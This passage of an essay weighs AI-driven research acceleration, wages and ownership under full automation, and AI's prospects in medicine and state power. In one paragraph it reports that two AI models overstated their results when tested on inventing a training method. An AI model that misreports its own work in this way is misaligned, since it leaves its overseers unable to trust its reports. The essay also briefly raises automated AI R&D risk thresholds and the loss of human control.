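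The calculation uses the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times, which means research effort would have to roughly double every year over the decade.

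AI research effort has been growing much faster than that. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. In their conservative scenario, developers stop scaling up training runs once AI matches human researchers, and no software feedback loop appears. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress.

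This margin leaves room for large errors in the inputs, but the result is more sensitive to the choice of formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version, which they credit to Trammell, where the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises technology growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. That is still more than a tenfold increase, but this version ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once they include it.

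They also accept that experiments, equipment and physical labor would slow progress, but reply that researchers with a vast supply of thinking could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. Robots could later carry these out. They add that the pace of technology is an average across fields, so huge advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones elsewhere. This last reply is weaker than the others, because slow progress in medicine, energy or construction could still hold back living standards.

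### How much research AI did in 2026

In 2026, AI matched the best human researchers on some of the hardest problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Ten days later, an internal Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The model did so with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth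 four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology, as GeekRadar reported.

AI's record in research on AI was more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so this figure is not the share of all research that AI did. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

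METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a more direct measure of the models' rate of improvement than completed tasks. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It does not accept payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

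METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026). On that estimate, Anthropic would have been moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. The twofold figure is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

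Even if AI doubles the speed of research, progress could then either keep accelerating or slow down. If *r* is below 1, later gains would come more and more slowly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early slowdown. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

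Invention was harder for AI than speeding up existing work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so they failed at checking as well as at invention. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI could have come up with the idea. The test covered only one invention, and the first two models were not the newest even in October, so it can't show that AI is generally unable to invent new methods.

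### Why mathematics may be a special case

Mathematics avoids several of the hardest parts of research. A proof needs no equipment, and mathematicians had already chosen the questions and stated them exactly, in some cases decades earlier. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. OpenAI released a version of its Unique Games proof for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, so mathematicians did not have to trust the model or find its mistakes themselves. An AI system can make thousands of attempts at a proof and discard the ones that fail.

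Chemistry depends on physical experiments. A proposed battery material might look perfect on paper and still crack after 300 charges, and someone or something has to build the cell to find out. Measurements contain errors, samples get contaminated, and it may take weeks of work to confirm whether a surprising result is real. Thinking can make experiments more informative, but it can't supply facts that nobody has measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics or drug development.

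Epoch AI's test suggests that robots are not the only reason for the difference. The models did poorly even though training methods are software and a computer can score the results automatically. Each attempt took time and computing power, and the models had to decide which of many vague possibilities to try. A laboratory scientist faces the same problem with slower and more expensive experiments.

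The gap might close quickly if simulations become accurate enough to replace much laboratory work, or if AI learns to choose experiments better than people do. Automated laboratories could also run thousands of tests at once. But a field where each test takes a month can fit only 120 successive rounds into a decade, even if each round contains a million tests. Progress in that field would speed up only as much as AI could learn more from each round.

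## Wages and ownership when machines can do every job

Even if machines could do every job, employers would still hire people wherever a person cost less than a machine, so wages would not necessarily fall to zero. But the way the economy sets wages would change. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains wages by which input is scarce. In farming societies land was scarce, and population growth kept most people near subsistence. Labor has been the scarce input in industrial economies, where average pay has risen about twentyfold. Once factories can make machines that do the same work as people, labor is no scarcer than the machines.

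### What a replaceable worker earns

In Restrepo's model, pay depends on the cost of the computing that would replace a worker. Suppose replacing a hospital cleaner takes 10^16 operations per second, and that this much computing would produce $30 worth of output an hour in some other use. The hospital won't pay a cleaner more than $30 an hour, since it could rent the computing for that price. Competition between employers stops it from paying much less, because every cleaner frees up $30 worth of computing. In general,

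wage = *A* × CEU

where *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing needed to replace the worker at whichever of their possible tasks is hardest for a computer. People do best by specializing in that task, which may not be the one that pays most today. Tidying a cluttered room could take far more computing than preparing accounts.

Better software does not automatically lower wages in this formula. If every task needed half as much computing, each unit of computing would also produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. Cleaners' wages would fall if software for cleaning improved faster than software for other work.

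Restrepo explains why AI would not leave bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, to people alone. This contradicts a common argument based on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. By that argument, AI would concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to people. But if AI produces all the energy and people grow all the food, a hundredfold increase in computing power can raise the energy supply just as much, while the number of farmers still limits the harvest. Food becomes so scarce relative to energy that it is worthwhile to move some computing into farming. The same reasoning applies to every essential kind of work, so AI ends up in all of them. Farmers can keep working alongside the machines, but they can earn no more than it would cost to have machines do the same work.

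The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth, so people may continue to do all of some kinds of it, but it won't necessarily pay well. If the computing to replace a potter cost $25 an hour, firms would leave pottery to people only while potters earned less than that.

### How the labor share falls

Since pay depends on the computing that workers save, Restrepo can put a ceiling on labor's share of income:

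labor share ≤ human compute / (total compute + human compute)

"Human compute" is the computing power needed to replace everyone. At 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for each of eight billion brains, it comes to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. The table starts from the combined capacity of the world's computers in 2023.

| Total computing power (operations per second) | Ceiling on labor share if a brain does 10^16 | Ceiling if a brain does 10^18 |
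|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | nearly 100 percent | nearly 100 percent |
| 10^24 | 99 percent | nearly 100 percent |
| 10^26 | 44 percent | 99 percent |
| 10^28 | 0.8 percent | 44 percent |
| 10^30 | 0.008 percent | 0.8 percent |

The ceiling applies only once AI does all bottleneck work, and it leaves out income from buildings, land and ordinary equipment. If computing power grew by 30 percent a year from its 2023 level, the ceiling would reach 50 percent after 43 to 61 years. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for running AI models, that would take 12 to 17 years. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10^18 as the capacity of all human brains combined, but Restrepo's number is for a single brain. With Lichtenberg's figure, the ceiling would already be 0.1 percent.

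Labor's share shrinks in this table because income from computing grows while total pay stays the same, so wages do not fall. Wages can rise quickly if AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes each unit of computing, and therefore each worker, more valuable. In the earlier example, where computing grew by 30 percent a year and output by about 40 percent, the model implies wage growth of about 10 percent a year. Workers would get much richer, but the incomes of computer owners would grow faster.

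### Whether workers gain overall

Restrepo argues that workers' total wages can't end up lower than in an economy without AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, earning the old wage. If that wage were higher than what they earned in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone as productively as possible.

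The argument depends on computing and labor being the only scarce inputs. Restrepo concedes that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land. The zone would also have to compete for trucks, ovens and other equipment. Individual workers can lose in any case. If computing power limits automation, pay moves gradually and total wages keep rising. If algorithms are the limit, an advance can suddenly cut pay for people whose last hard task machines can now do, while people whose tasks machines still can't do earn a temporary premium.

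Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the gains to workers much less certain than Restrepo does. Restrepo compares full automation with none at all, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation might hurt workers. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling labor and computing doubles output, because materials such as rare earths could run short. People may also eventually have enough of some goods, and as they get richer they shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education.

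Their other main objection is that full automation could be a long way off. By one measure, annual growth in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. One analysis they cite finds that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also point to the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which was 16 percent when they wrote, but later models have scored far higher. Costs are still a good reason to expect a delay between when work can be automated and when it is, but they don't affect Restrepo's conclusions about where the economy ends up.

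### When wages rise, stall or fall

Equipment and land matter more in Trammell and Korinek's analysis, although the simplest case includes neither. In the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in capital, wages rise 5.5-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2, even though labor's share of income falls. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, wages do not change. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment catches up. If their skills differ, total pay for existing workers must rise, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

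Wages can fall if robots draw equipment away from workers. Suppose an investor can either buy a truck for a driver or buy a robot that needs no human help. As robots improve, more money goes into robots and less into trucks, and drivers with fewer trucks produce less. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages then rise only if

*g*_B > *g*_A × *a*/(1 − *a*)

where *g*_B is the growth rate of workers' own productivity, *g*_A is the rate at which robots improve, and *a* is the share of income that equipment earns in the part of the economy that employs people. If *a* is one third, workers have to improve at least half as fast as robots. If robots doubled in efficiency while workers stayed the same, wages would fall by 29 percent.

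Scarce land also tends to lower wages, because a growing number of machines and people have to share it. If robots and people are perfect or very nearly perfect substitutes and only the robots improve, wages fall. With land and other natural resources earning 5 percent of income, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is below 20. If resources earned 10 percent, the limit would be 10.

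These cases start from machines that can already replace people throughout the economy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the transition to that point and describe it as a race between automation and investment. A simple version has many identical tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and each machine works as fast as one person on the tasks it can do. The table gives wages as a multiple of their level before any automation.

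| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 machines per worker | Wage with 99 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70 percent | 4.3 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 1 | 30 |
| 95 percent | 1 | 19 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 |

Automation helps workers at first, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. With nine machines per worker, this gain has disappeared by the time machines can do 90 percent of tasks. There are then too few machines to do everything they could, so a worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine. With 99 machines per worker, this doesn't happen until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still require people. Faster investment postpones the collapse.

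Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, output and wages both keep rising at about their pace over the past century.
- If full automation takes 20 years, growth speeds up greatly, but wages collapse as it approaches.
- If it takes five years, growth is about ten times its usual rate and wages collapse sooner.
- If AI quickly automates many jobs but a long tail of hard tasks remains, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up.

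They also find that automating research raises wages, while scarce minerals or other fixed inputs worsen the decline in wages. Deliberately slowing automation would benefit workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

These simulations are least reliable in predicting how low wages end up. Trammell and Korinek point out that many versions of the model fit the same historical data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. The prediction that wages will rise and then may fall is better supported than any particular final wage.

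### Horses and the case for human work

Trammell and Korinek's comparison with horses, and a similar one with sailboats, shows that a better substitute need not eliminate spending on the older option. But spending could hold steady by going to a few expensive racehorses while most working horses disappeared. Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe the human equivalent in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, where workers' total income would fall by 60 percent if four out of five jobs disappeared, even if average pay doubled in the rest.

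People also have advantages that horses lacked, since they can own machines and choose to spend their income on one another's services. But people need food and housing. If demand for land to run machines drives up land prices, a wage could be positive and still not cover rent.

A stronger case for human work rests on what people want to buy. Machine-made goods would become extremely cheap, so buyers might spend most of their money on things that have to come from a person. Suppose people initially split their spending equally between machine-made goods and human services, and regard the two as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. If machine output then grows a hundredfold while human services stay fixed, the elasticity formula implies that 99 percent of spending goes to human services and labor's share of income almost doubles.

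Korinek and Suh consider a milder scenario in which society reserves some "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do every job.

Whether most income goes to capital depends on how people view machine-made alternatives to human services. An audience that wants to see a person sing has no obvious machine substitute, but many restaurant customers might accept a robot waiter for a tenth of the price. If most services are like the restaurant, spending will shift to machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think most income can go to capital even if machines don't take over every job, as long as customers regard a machine-made alternative as reasonably close. They add that wages could still be very high in absolute terms. Nobody knows how tastes will develop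 in a much richer world, so demand for human work could be either high or low.

### Who would own the machines

If labor's share does shrink, what people own will matter more than what they can do. Skills are unequal, but everyone has only one brain. Capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, measure inequality in the United States with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, they estimate that it is well over 0.9, based on how much different groups own:

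| American households by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 54 percent |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent |
| Next 40 percent | 6 percent |
| Bottom 50 percent | 1 percent |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold roughly half of their wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary homes that would contribute little to an automated economy.

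Trammell and Patel argue that the gap would also keep widening. Rich families tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. If capital earned 30 percent a year, a family that reinvested 60 percent of its capital income would, after 30 years, be 25 times as rich as a family that started with the same wealth but reinvested only 20 percent. In the past, large-scale saving has partly offset its own effect on inequality, because adding machines without adding workers lowered the return on capital and raised wages. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless something interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but would be right about an economy in which machines replace workers.

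Of their critics, Albrecht (2026) engages most closely with their economics, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. Albrecht points out that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent, which would happen only if new machines remained profitable no matter how many already existed. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines have to keep earning 33 percent of their price every year.

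Albrecht is right that the extreme outcome needs much more than easy substitution, but the threshold may not be very hard to reach. Binder estimates that automated industry could double in about 1.5 years if it reinvested everything. That implies an annual return of almost 60 percent after ordinary wear, which leaves considerable room for obsolescence. Even a capital share of 70 or 80 percent, which Albrecht accepts as possible, would greatly increase the importance of ownership.

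Inequality may not be the main problem. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept others owning galaxies in exchange for great wealth and a much longer life. Very small taxes could pay for this, because if output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal today's entire output. But Mowshowitz doubts that people would keep control of their property, or of the government that collects the taxes, in a world run largely by AI.

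### Sharing the income

Trammell and Patel favor a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the very rich. Albrecht objects that workers might pay for it. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and the government takes half the return, an investment has to earn 8 percent before tax. Investors would stop building machines that earned less, and workers with less equipment would be less productive and earn lower wages. This objection is serious while workers' productivity still depends on equipment, but it has less force after full automation, because wages no longer rise when capital accumulates. The tax would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

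Investors could also move their money abroad, and fast growth would make this easier. An investor who put all new income into a low-tax country would have twice as much there as in the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but within a year at a 100 percent return. A flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, but would leave ownership as concentrated as before. Land can't move abroad to escape a tax on natural resources, but such a tax could raise only about 5 percent of income, which is all that resources earn.

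Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a model where AI software can be copied freely, which makes the hardware it runs on the scarce input. After full automation, nearly all income in the model goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital.

| Policy | What people receive | Effect on income inequality after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | A personal share of the nation's capital, which they can't sell | Strong, and also spreads ownership |
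| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | An equal cash payment, or basic income | Strong, but ownership stays concentrated |
| Permits to build compute and robots, sold by the state | An equal share of the revenue | Similar to a capital tax, but harder to evade |
| Tax on consumption, land or energy | A basic income | Weaker |
| Tax on the use of AI models | A basic income | Almost none in the long run |

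A tax on AI use could reduce inequality for a while, but it would lose its effect as software's share of income fell. A basic income needs to grow with capital income, because a fixed payment would soon be trivial. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favor a tax-funded basic income if nearly all income goes to capital.

The size of the tax matters as much as the type. If all income came from capital and the government shared the revenue equally, a 40 percent tax would lower the Gini coefficient by 40 percent. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as a plausible Gini coefficient for income after full automation, before the gap starts to widen further. Lowering that to today's 0.42 would take a tax of about 56 percent, if nobody avoided it or saved less because of it.

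Growiec and colleagues expect basic capital to be more politically durable than basic income, because a basic income would give owners reasons to hide taxable income and lobby for smaller payments. But the effect of basic capital would disappear if people could sell their shares, since those who needed money would sell to those who had it. Little direct evidence exists on either policy. Basic income trials have generally improved well-being without greatly reducing work, but no country has adopted such a payment permanently. The trials also took place in economies where most people could still earn a living from a job.

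## What automated research could do for health

Medicine is a useful test of how much unlimited research labor could achieve, because developing a new treatment takes both thinking and experiments on people. AI could supply almost any amount of thinking. But if a drug is meant to stop cancer from returning within five years, researchers have to wait five years to find out whether it does.

### Amodei's argument

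In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of being created. Amodei, a former biologist, envisions a "virtual biologist" that would do nearly everything human biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do.

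Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

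This evidence is suggestive, but it comes only from ideas that worked, and connections look easier in hindsight. Amodei also concedes five limits on what intelligence can do:

- experiments take time, because cells, animals and patients respond at their own pace and one experiment often depends on the last
- good data is scarce, and a measurement rarely isolates one effect from thousands of others
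- some systems are too complex to predict or to change precisely
- laws, habits and institutions cause delays, including the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws can't be broken

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, until AI finds ways around some of them. Because of these limits, he is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

| Condition | Prediction for the 5 to 10 years | Exceptions Amodei allows |
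|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Germs that quickly evolve resistance |
| Cancer | At least 95 percent fewer cases and deaths | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
| Aging | A lifespan of 150 | Nobody may know yet whether it has worked |

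The cancer prediction goes beyond speeding up the current trend. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would be 64 percent lower after 50 years and 87 percent lower after 100. A 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years.

### How the claim has changed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the prediction of a century's progress in a decade, but adds that many of powerful AI's effects on society may appear a few years after the technology does. In September 2026 he said it was possible to cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years if AI took part in every stage of biomedical research and development, according to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

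In November, when Anthropic was selling shares to the public, Amodei told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." He left out the conditions in his 2024 essay. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay had made the timeline depend on powerful AI and had set a different goal for each disease.

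The dates have hardly moved, but the fast scenario has become the forecast. The essay suggested that its whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years if AI advanced quickly, which meant between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036.

### Where the years go

According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years, much of it spent on testing and regulatory review. Only about one in ten candidates gets through the process. The table describes an imaginary drug, with round numbers chosen to fit these totals.

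| Stage | Purpose | Years | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a promising molecule | 3 | |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Check basic safety | 1 | All, for simplicity |
| Phase 1 trial | Find a safe dose in a few people | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| Phase 2 trial | See whether the drug seems to work | 2.5 | 30 percent |
| Phase 3 trial | Confirm it in a large group | 3 | 60 percent |
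| Review | Let a regulator examine the evidence | 1 | 90 percent |

If AI made discovery instant, a successful drug would take 9 years instead of 12. But most candidates fail, so patients may care more about how long they have to wait for the first one that works. Suppose a company tries candidates one at a time and starts on the next as soon as one fails. Then

average wait = average time spent on each candidate / chance that a candidate succeeds

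The average candidate takes 7.6 years, because most fail before the later stages. Each has a 9.7 percent chance of success, so the average wait for a success is 79 years.

| Change | Time for one successful drug | Candidates that succeed | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 10 percent | 79 years |
| Instant discovery | 9 years | 10 percent | 48 years |
| Instant discovery, and twice as many pass Phase 2 | 9 years | 19 percent | 27 years |
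| Instant discovery, and every candidate works | 9 years | 100 percent | 9 years |
| The same, with testing and review in one year | 1 year | 100 percent | 1 year |

Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate without speeding up discovery would cut the wait to 43 years, so in this example it helps slightly more than instant discovery does.

Companies test many candidates at once. If 20 start together and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. But if all 20 act on the wrong protein, they will all fail. This is a particular danger with Alzheimer's, because researchers still don't know exactly what causes it. AI would be more useful for working out the cause than for designing another thousand molecules based on a mistaken theory.

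Even if every candidate worked, nine years of testing would leave time for only one round of drugs in a decade. Amodei expects that even powerful AI would need "a few tries," so the prediction depends on much shorter trials.

### What could shorten a trial

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. A trial with conventional error rates needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a rise in recovery from 50 to 55 percent, but fewer than 20 to detect a rise from 50 to 90 percent. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks drugs that work very well could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

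A small trial can't establish safety, however. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The COVID vaccines were also unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the virus that the benefit showed up within months. A trial of a drug meant to prevent a disease 20 years later couldn't show the benefit that quickly.

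For slow diseases, researchers can use a *surrogate measure*, an early sign that predicts the outcome patients care about. They might measure whether a tumor shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But a drug can shrink tumors without extending life, so researchers first have to show that the measure is reliable, which itself takes long studies.

Simulations might eventually replace some experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* cautions that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, since a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Simulating a whole patient would be much harder. Amodei hopes, more modestly, that better cell and animal models will predict human responses well enough to reduce the number of repeat trials.

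AI can also take over paperwork. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Anthropic's founders told investors the company's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes. If that saved three months in each of the three phases, the imaginary drug would arrive nine months sooner.

### What AI had achieved by 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns the early stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) attached, including at least one for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, had reported 19 percent, according to 凤凰网's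 *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialized models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected which designs to test.

The models did better when they started from existing molecules. They rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 70 percent of the new versions attached to their targets. For fragments of five antibodies already used as treatments, the figure was 66 percent.

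It is impressive that a general-purpose model can do this, but finding a protein that attaches to its target is only part of the discovery stage. The protein might be toxic, break down in the blood or have no effect on the disease.

At least one drug developed with AI has shown signs of working in patients. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a Phase 2 trial of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging but far from proof, because each group had fewer than 20 patients. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug extends life.

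AI may also have begun to find new tools. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude discovered a molecular machine that could be a new mechanism for editing genes. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries like this one. If it proves as useful as CRISPR, that would be good evidence that more intelligence leads to more such discoveries.

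### Trials, regulation and access

People who develop drugs mostly reject the ten-year claim. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, called the vision appealing but unlikely, because large parts of biology remain unknown and randomized trials in humans still limit the pace. He expects steady, gradual progress, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) adds that cancer is more than one disease and dismisses the promise about mental illness as fantasy.

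Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms that were given 10,000 compounds to analyze, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is a fair warning about past promises, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could do all of a biologist's work, because analyzing a list of compounds is the kind of narrow task that Amodei says people wrongly picture when they think of AI in biology.

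Ricks's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even to perfect researchers. Amodei accepts that trials are necessary but thinks bureaucracy adds needless delay, and argues that regulators could have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months. Governments could remove that delay by changing the rules, but a drug's effects would still take months or years to appear in the body.

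A cure also has to reach people. Amodei says medicines have an unusually good record of coming into use once developed, but he concedes that eradicating infectious diseases worldwide depends on poverty and inequality. Some treatments are also hard to deliver. In CAR-T therapy, for example, a hospital takes immune cells from the patient, has them reprogrammed to attack the cancer, and returns them to the body. AI that did only research could invent many such treatments without providing the staff to give them. Full automation would include manufacturing and nursing, so it could do more for access than automated research alone.

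### Living to 150

Amodei defends the lifespan prediction by pointing out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75. But doubling it again, to 150, would mean adding 75 years rather than 35. That is about twice the entire gain since industrialization, according to figures Muehlhauser collected. Another century with the same gain as the last would bring life expectancy to 110.

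The earlier gains also came largely from preventing deaths in childhood. In a population where a third of people die at age 1 and everyone else dies at 60, life expectancy is about 40. If medicine prevents all the early deaths, life expectancy rises to 60, even though nobody lives past 60. Countries where almost all children survive can't repeat this. Curing a disease of old age adds fewer years, because the same people soon fall ill with something else.

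Reaching 150 would therefore require slowing aging itself. Amodei accepts that this is a different problem but relies on the long-run trend continuing anyway. He adds that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These examples show that longer lives are biologically possible in some animals, but not how hard they would be to achieve in people, whose longest documented lifespan is 122 years.

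Researchers could detect a modest effect on aging fairly quickly. Suppose 10,000 people in their seventies join a five-year drug trial, half of them on a placebo, and 2 percent of the placebo group die each year. About 480 people in that group would die during the trial. If the drug cut the risk of death by a fifth, about 390 of those taking it would die, a large enough difference to be convincing.

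Directly showing that a drug lets people live to 150 would take decades. A 60-year-old who started taking it in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2120. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of aging, which would let researchers compare treatments in months or years. The measure would have to stay accurate even when companies designed drugs to improve it, since a drug might change the measure without slowing aging.

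He also suggests that people who expected to live to 150 might survive long enough to benefit from later advances, and so live as long as they wanted. He grants that this may not be biologically possible. It would also require each new treatment to arrive before the benefits of the previous one ran out.

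## What full automation would do to the balance of power between states

States have needed people to staff their factories, armies and laboratories, so a large population has been an important source of national power. Full automation would let machines do this work. A country with few people but plenty of chips, robots and energy could then become stronger than a far more populous one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI chips to replace population as a basis of power. The shift could come through a larger economy, armed forces that no longer depend on population size, or a lead in weapons research.

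### Outgrowing other countries

A larger economy can pay for more weapons, research and foreign aid. Suppose a country that produces 25 percent of world output automates all its work and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. After *n* years,

leader's share = 25 × 1.30^*n* / (25 × 1.30^*n* + 75 × 1.03^*n*)

| Length of the head start | Leader's share of world output at the end |
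|---|---|
| 4 months | 26 percent |
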